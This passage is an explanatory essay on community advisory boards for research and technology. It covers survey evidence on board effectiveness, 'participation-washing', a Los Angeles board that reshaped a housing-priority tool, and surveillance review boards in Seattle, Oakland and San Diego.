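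Members wanted to join before researchers had settled on a question, to receive the findings, and to hold some meetings in the community. They also wanted researchers to help their organisations show that their programmes worked. One member suggested treating an advisory board like a board of directors, which can dismiss the executive. Few universities would agree to that, but without such power an advisory board can do little when researchers ignore it.

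Members drew on their experience of several boards, so the interviews are not an assessment of the Bronx board in particular. Safo and colleagues also heard some positive stories and thought many of the researchers' mistakes were unintentional, but they didn't interview the researchers.

Questionnaires can miss this kind of frustration. For *Development and pilot of a tool evaluating community-engaged group processes*, Allen, Graff and colleagues (2025) emailed a survey to 59 members of five advisory groups at a health research centre linked to the University of Minnesota. Twenty-three people completed it, nine of them community members and 14 academic staff and faculty. The team divided each answer by the highest number on its scale, so the best possible score was 1. Average scores for how the groups worked ranged from 0.85 for leadership to 0.89 for shared values, compared with 0.79 for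 research results.

Allen and colleagues interpreted the scores as strong agreement, but on the survey's seven-point scale "mostly agree" would give 0.86. The averages also combine answers from community and academic respondents, and a disproportionate share of the answers came from two of the five groups. More than half of the surveys were never returned, and members who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

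The researchers then invited the community respondents to group conversations, and eight took part. These members were satisfied overall, and one described how a community idea for a heart health app had become a product. But they also said that the institution dominated final decisions about funding and research priorities, and that academics often failed to follow up on decisions. People who had given fairly high marks could therefore still have serious complaints, since a member may like their colleagues but object to the university's rules.

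### When participation becomes a seal of approval

A powerless board may be worse than no board. A company can consult the board after making the main decisions, accept a few small changes, and present the product as one that the community helped to shape. If the company had consulted nobody, its critics could point that out.

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) use the term "participation-washing" for consulting people without letting them influence decisions. They point out that experts may hold the workshops that cities require before approving a building project, then disregard what people say. The requirement can make this more likely, because the developer only has to prove that a workshop took place.

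Sloane and colleagues divide participation into work, consultation and justice. Work includes the unpaid labour of people whose clicks and photographs train a system, often without their knowledge. Consultation is a short project in which designers ask for opinions. Justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), a paper on general-purpose AI models, notes that these categories resemble Arnstein's ladder. A board that meets for one academic year to comment on other people's studies is closer to consultation than to justice.

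The charge is partly about the company's motive, which outsiders can rarely prove, but they can more easily check the dates. If the design was final before the board first met, the board can't have influenced it, and a company that claims it did is misleading people, whatever it intended.

Birhane and colleagues share the worry and give an older example. British colonial governments in Africa ruled partly through local chiefs, which made the arrangement look participatory while the colonial power kept control. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and Birhane wrote it while interning at DeepMind, so the criticism also comes from within the industry.

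They still support participation, which can give designers knowledge they lack and give participants skills, contacts and more control over their lives. These benefits may take years to appear and be hard to measure, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits could make a useful board look wasteful. But a company can also defend an ineffective board by claiming that its benefits are intangible.

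Birhane and colleagues also argue that participation can't replace democratic government. This matters most for decisions that involve the state's coercive power, such as those about policing, because citizens have a right to hold the decision-makers to account. Google's roundtable of equity specialists could help the company find harms in a product. It had no veto, but even with one it couldn't have consented to police use of the product on the public's behalf.

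### A Los Angeles board that sent researchers back

Some boards do change important decisions. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* (Rice and Young, 2025) describes one in Los Angeles that helped revise a questionnaire for deciding which homeless people should get housing first. A public committee had asked for research into whether the existing tool was unfair to Black people. The 21-member board included service providers, public agency employees and people who had been homeless.

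The board helped choose what the tool should predict before the researchers built their model. They settled on whether a person would have at least one of several bad outcomes within two years, such as a mental health crisis, a jail booking or death. The researchers used 71,747 past assessments and a statistical method that drops questions that add little to the prediction. Community partners had complained that the assessment took too long, so the researchers cut it to nine questions.

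The board and a second group of agency leaders and funders objected that the short version left out important signs of drug use and mental illness. The method can drop a question because its answers overlap with those to another question, even if caseworkers consider both essential. The team therefore ran the model 1,000 times on resampled data and listed every question it used at least once. The final version had 19 questions.

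It was 11% more accurate than the nine-question version. The error that worried the team most was rating people as not vulnerable when they later had a bad outcome. The rate of this error fell from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black people and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino people.

Those are large improvements, but a tool can make fewer errors of this kind by rating more people as vulnerable, which doesn't help when there are too few homes. The gain in accuracy suggests that this doesn't fully explain the improvements. The next figure to check would be the share of people wrongly rated as vulnerable.

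The board then objected to how caseworkers asked the questions. Members feared that Black clients, women, and gay and transgender clients would hide experiences such as drug use or violence from an interviewer they didn't trust. Some members joined a working group that rewrote the questions, and the board voted on the wording and tested it in role-plays. The city's homelessness agency has since moved to adopt the new tool, though its effect on who gets housing is unknown.

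This case is the best evidence against the claim that boards only approve finished work, because the researchers changed both the model and the interviews. However, the account comes from the researchers themselves, and the conditions were unusually good. The agencies that would use the tool took part in the planning, so the advice reached people who could act on it. The Seattle speech board, by contrast, advised a university team that had no control over Apple's or Amazon's software.

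### City boards with a role in law

Some cities guarantee a board a chance to comment before officials use a surveillance technology. Seattle, Oakland and San Diego all have such a board, but in each city the elected council makes the decision:

| City | The board's role | A decision that went against it | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Reviews an impact report and makes recommendations, to which the city's chief technology officer must respond | Police cameras, 2024 | The mayor paused the programme's expansion but turned on cameras near the stadiums |
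| Oakland | Sends recommendations to the council | Police camera contract, 2025 | The commission was still meeting in June |
| San Diego | Reviews new and existing technologies and advises the council | Licence plate readers, 2025 | The board was still meeting in July, and the council withdrew approval of the readers in November |

Seattle requires its Community Surveillance Working Group to review each impact report before the city council votes. In October 2024 the council approved street cameras and software for a police "real-time crime centre", although a majority of the group opposed any trial, as The Urbanist reported. In 2025 the council expanded the programme to more streets and allowed the police to use hundreds of traffic cameras.

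In March 2026, Mayor Katie Wilson paused further expansion of the programme pending an audit and invited residents to a town hall meeting (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2026). In June, however, she decided to turn on cameras near the stadiums before the football World Cup, a decision Councilmember Kettle commended (Seattle City Council, 2026). The law required the city to hear and answer the group's objections, but did not require anyone to act on them.

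Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has one seat for each of the seven council districts, one at-large seat and one for the mayor, according to its *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). This spreads members across the city better than recruiting through a researcher's contacts would, but two of the nine seats were vacant in September 2025.

In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a contract with Flock Safety, which makes licence plate readers and other cameras. A council committee then declined to approve the contract, as Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reported. In December the full council voted to expand the camera network anyway, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network amid sharp privacy debate* (2025).

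Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025) reported that Brian Hofer, a former chair of the commission, had already sued the city that November over the police department's conduct. Unlike an advisory commission, a court can order a city to obey its own law.

In April 2026, however, members of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission backed a favourable recommendation on another police surveillance tool, according to the commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026). The commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commissions Agenda* (2026) shows that five members voted at the June meeting.

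**San Diego.** The San Diego City Council created its board to advise the mayor and council. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A city department holds a public meeting in every council district where it would use the technology.
2. It sends the board an impact report and a proposed policy on how staff may use the technology.
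3. The board recommends the technology, recommends it with changes to the policy, objects to the policy or makes no recommendation.
4. The council decides whether the benefits outweigh the costs, whether civil rights are safe, and whether an effective alternative would cost less and do less harm to those rights.
5. If the council approves, the department reports every year, and the board and council review the technology again.

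If the board does not act within 90 days, the department can go to the council without the board's advice. This deadline prevents a board from blocking a technology by delay, but an overloaded board can miss its chance to advise.

In 2023 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board advised the city council to reject a police proposal to bring back cameras on streetlights. The council approved the cameras by seven votes to two, and plate readers by six to three, as Cities Today reported. In November 2025 the board advised the city to stop using the plate readers until it had made several changes. The board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) asked for a written assurance from Flock that it had not shared data improperly, regular checks on the company, a proper response to residents' complaints, and a clear division of duties between the police and the city's technology staff.

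A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to ignore the advice, according to 10News. On 9 December the full council approved the police policy for the readers by five votes to three, with one abstention, the Times of San Diego reported. The board still had some effect. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports that the police agreed to "accept or consider" most of its recommendations, although agreeing to consider a recommendation is a weak commitment.

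In June 2026 a majority of the council voted to continue the Flock contract, but on 16 November the council voted unanimously to end the use of Flock, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a news item reposted by the advocacy group PANA. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that the council also withdrew its approval of the streetlight cameras by five votes to two.

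The board can't take much of the credit for the council's reversal, because the council had the board's advice in both December and June but made opposite decisions. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) links the reversal to growing concern about privacy and police abuse. The board had also recommended a halt until the police made changes, not a permanent end. The yearly review may have mattered more than any one recommendation, because it gave council members a regular occasion to reconsider.

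A board also can't review technology it isn't told about. In December 2025 the San Diego police acquired Flock Nova, software that combines data from sources such as plate readers and emergency calls. The city decided that the law didn't cover the software and told neither the board nor the council, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). The police said they weren't using it. The board's chair, Tim Blood, didn't dispute the decision but wanted members to take part in making such decisions. In July the board asked the city attorney to explain how the city decides what counts as surveillance technology, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026).

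### Who does the work

Running a board takes a lot of time, most of it outside meetings. In Seattle, Jay Cunningham and six students had to recruit the organisations, agree terms with each one and prepare every session.

A large charity can send a policy officer to a meeting, but a small one may have to send the person who runs its food bank. The Minnesota members also said that talking about inequality in their own communities was emotionally tiring, and that if a project went badly, they would still live there after the researchers had left. They asked universities to hire community members for research jobs instead of relying only on stipends, and to pay partners in ways that put less strain on their finances.

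A heavy workload can weaken a board's legal right to comment, as it has in San Diego. The board's members are volunteers, and the city has no paid privacy specialists to support them. StateScoop reported that at one point the city had 300 technologies for the board to review and hadn't finished reviewing any. To meet a September 2026 deadline, the board would have needed to review seven or eight a month. By July 2026, 24 remained, though exemptions the city added in 2024 may explain part of the drop.

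Paying members would be cheap compared with the technology. The Los Angeles board paid $100 for each two-hour meeting. If all 21 members had attended all 16 meetings and working groups, the total would have been $33,600 over about three years. At the same rate, San Diego could pay seven members for 12 meetings a year with $8,400, about 0.4% of the roughly $2 million a year that the plate readers cost. Hiring a privacy specialist would cost far more but might save the members more time.

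Research boards are less secure than city boards because they often depend on a single grant. One member in the Bronx complained that boards had "very limited life beyond the term of the contract". US agencies cancelled many research grants in 2025, including grants for work on health inequality, and a board that relied on one of them could have suddenly lost its budget. No one seems to have counted how many boards closed or shrank in 2025 and 2026, and doing so would be difficult because a board can stop meeting without anyone announcing it.

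### A local board and a worldwide product

Software companies make much of their money by selling the same product in many places without a matching rise in costs. Sloane and colleagues point out that partnerships don't scale this way. For example, although a company can copy a speech recogniser to another country in minutes, the trust that a researcher has built in Seattle doesn't transfer with it.

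Suppose a company sells a voice assistant in 50 languages and forms three boards for each language. If each board has ten members and meets eight times a year, paying each member $100 per meeting would cost $1.2 million a year. A large company could afford that, but it would also need staff who know 150 communities, and its engineers would receive advice from 1,200 meetings a year.

If a company consulted boards in different cities, much of their advice would conflict. A board in Atlanta might ask the company to collect more recordings of African American English, while one in Seattle might ask it to collect none because of police surveillance. If the company trains a single model for both cities, it can't follow both boards. Letting each city switch features on or off would help with some disagreements, but not with a community's objection to the training itself.

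Sloane and colleagues recommend designing each consultation for its setting and budgeting for new participation when a product spreads. They also propose a searchable database of failed designs, including failed attempts at participation, so that a team in one country can learn from mistakes made in another. Such a database would be useful, but companies have little incentive to publish their failures.

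Companies can also employ people to work between engineers and communities. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) calls them "brokers" and examines how they manage differences in power during a system's development. A good broker could explain a community's objection in terms engineers can act on, but one on the company's payroll may find it hard to report that the community wants the company to leave.

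Organising each board around one use of a technology may be more practical than trying to represent every user. A hospital that wants to use speech recognition for medical notes could ask a board of its own patients and staff what errors they would accept, and refuse to buy a product that doesn't meet their standard. The board wouldn't need to decide what the software should do in a car or a police station. This gives local people influence through the buyer, but doesn't help someone who uses a free voice assistant on a phone.

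Communities can also build technology themselves. Birhane and colleagues describe Masakhane, a network in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. Participants voted on meeting agendas, moved between roles, and collected and checked the data. They produced tests for translation from English into 39 African languages. The network covered many languages by involving people who spoke them, without relying on a single board to represent the continent.

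Open results can benefit companies more than the people who produced them, since companies have the computing power to use them. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, then set rules to keep companies from taking the data. They insisted that Māori people build any technology based on the recordings and benefit most from it. That gives the community far more control than a seat on a company's board would, but the community also has to find the engineers and the money.
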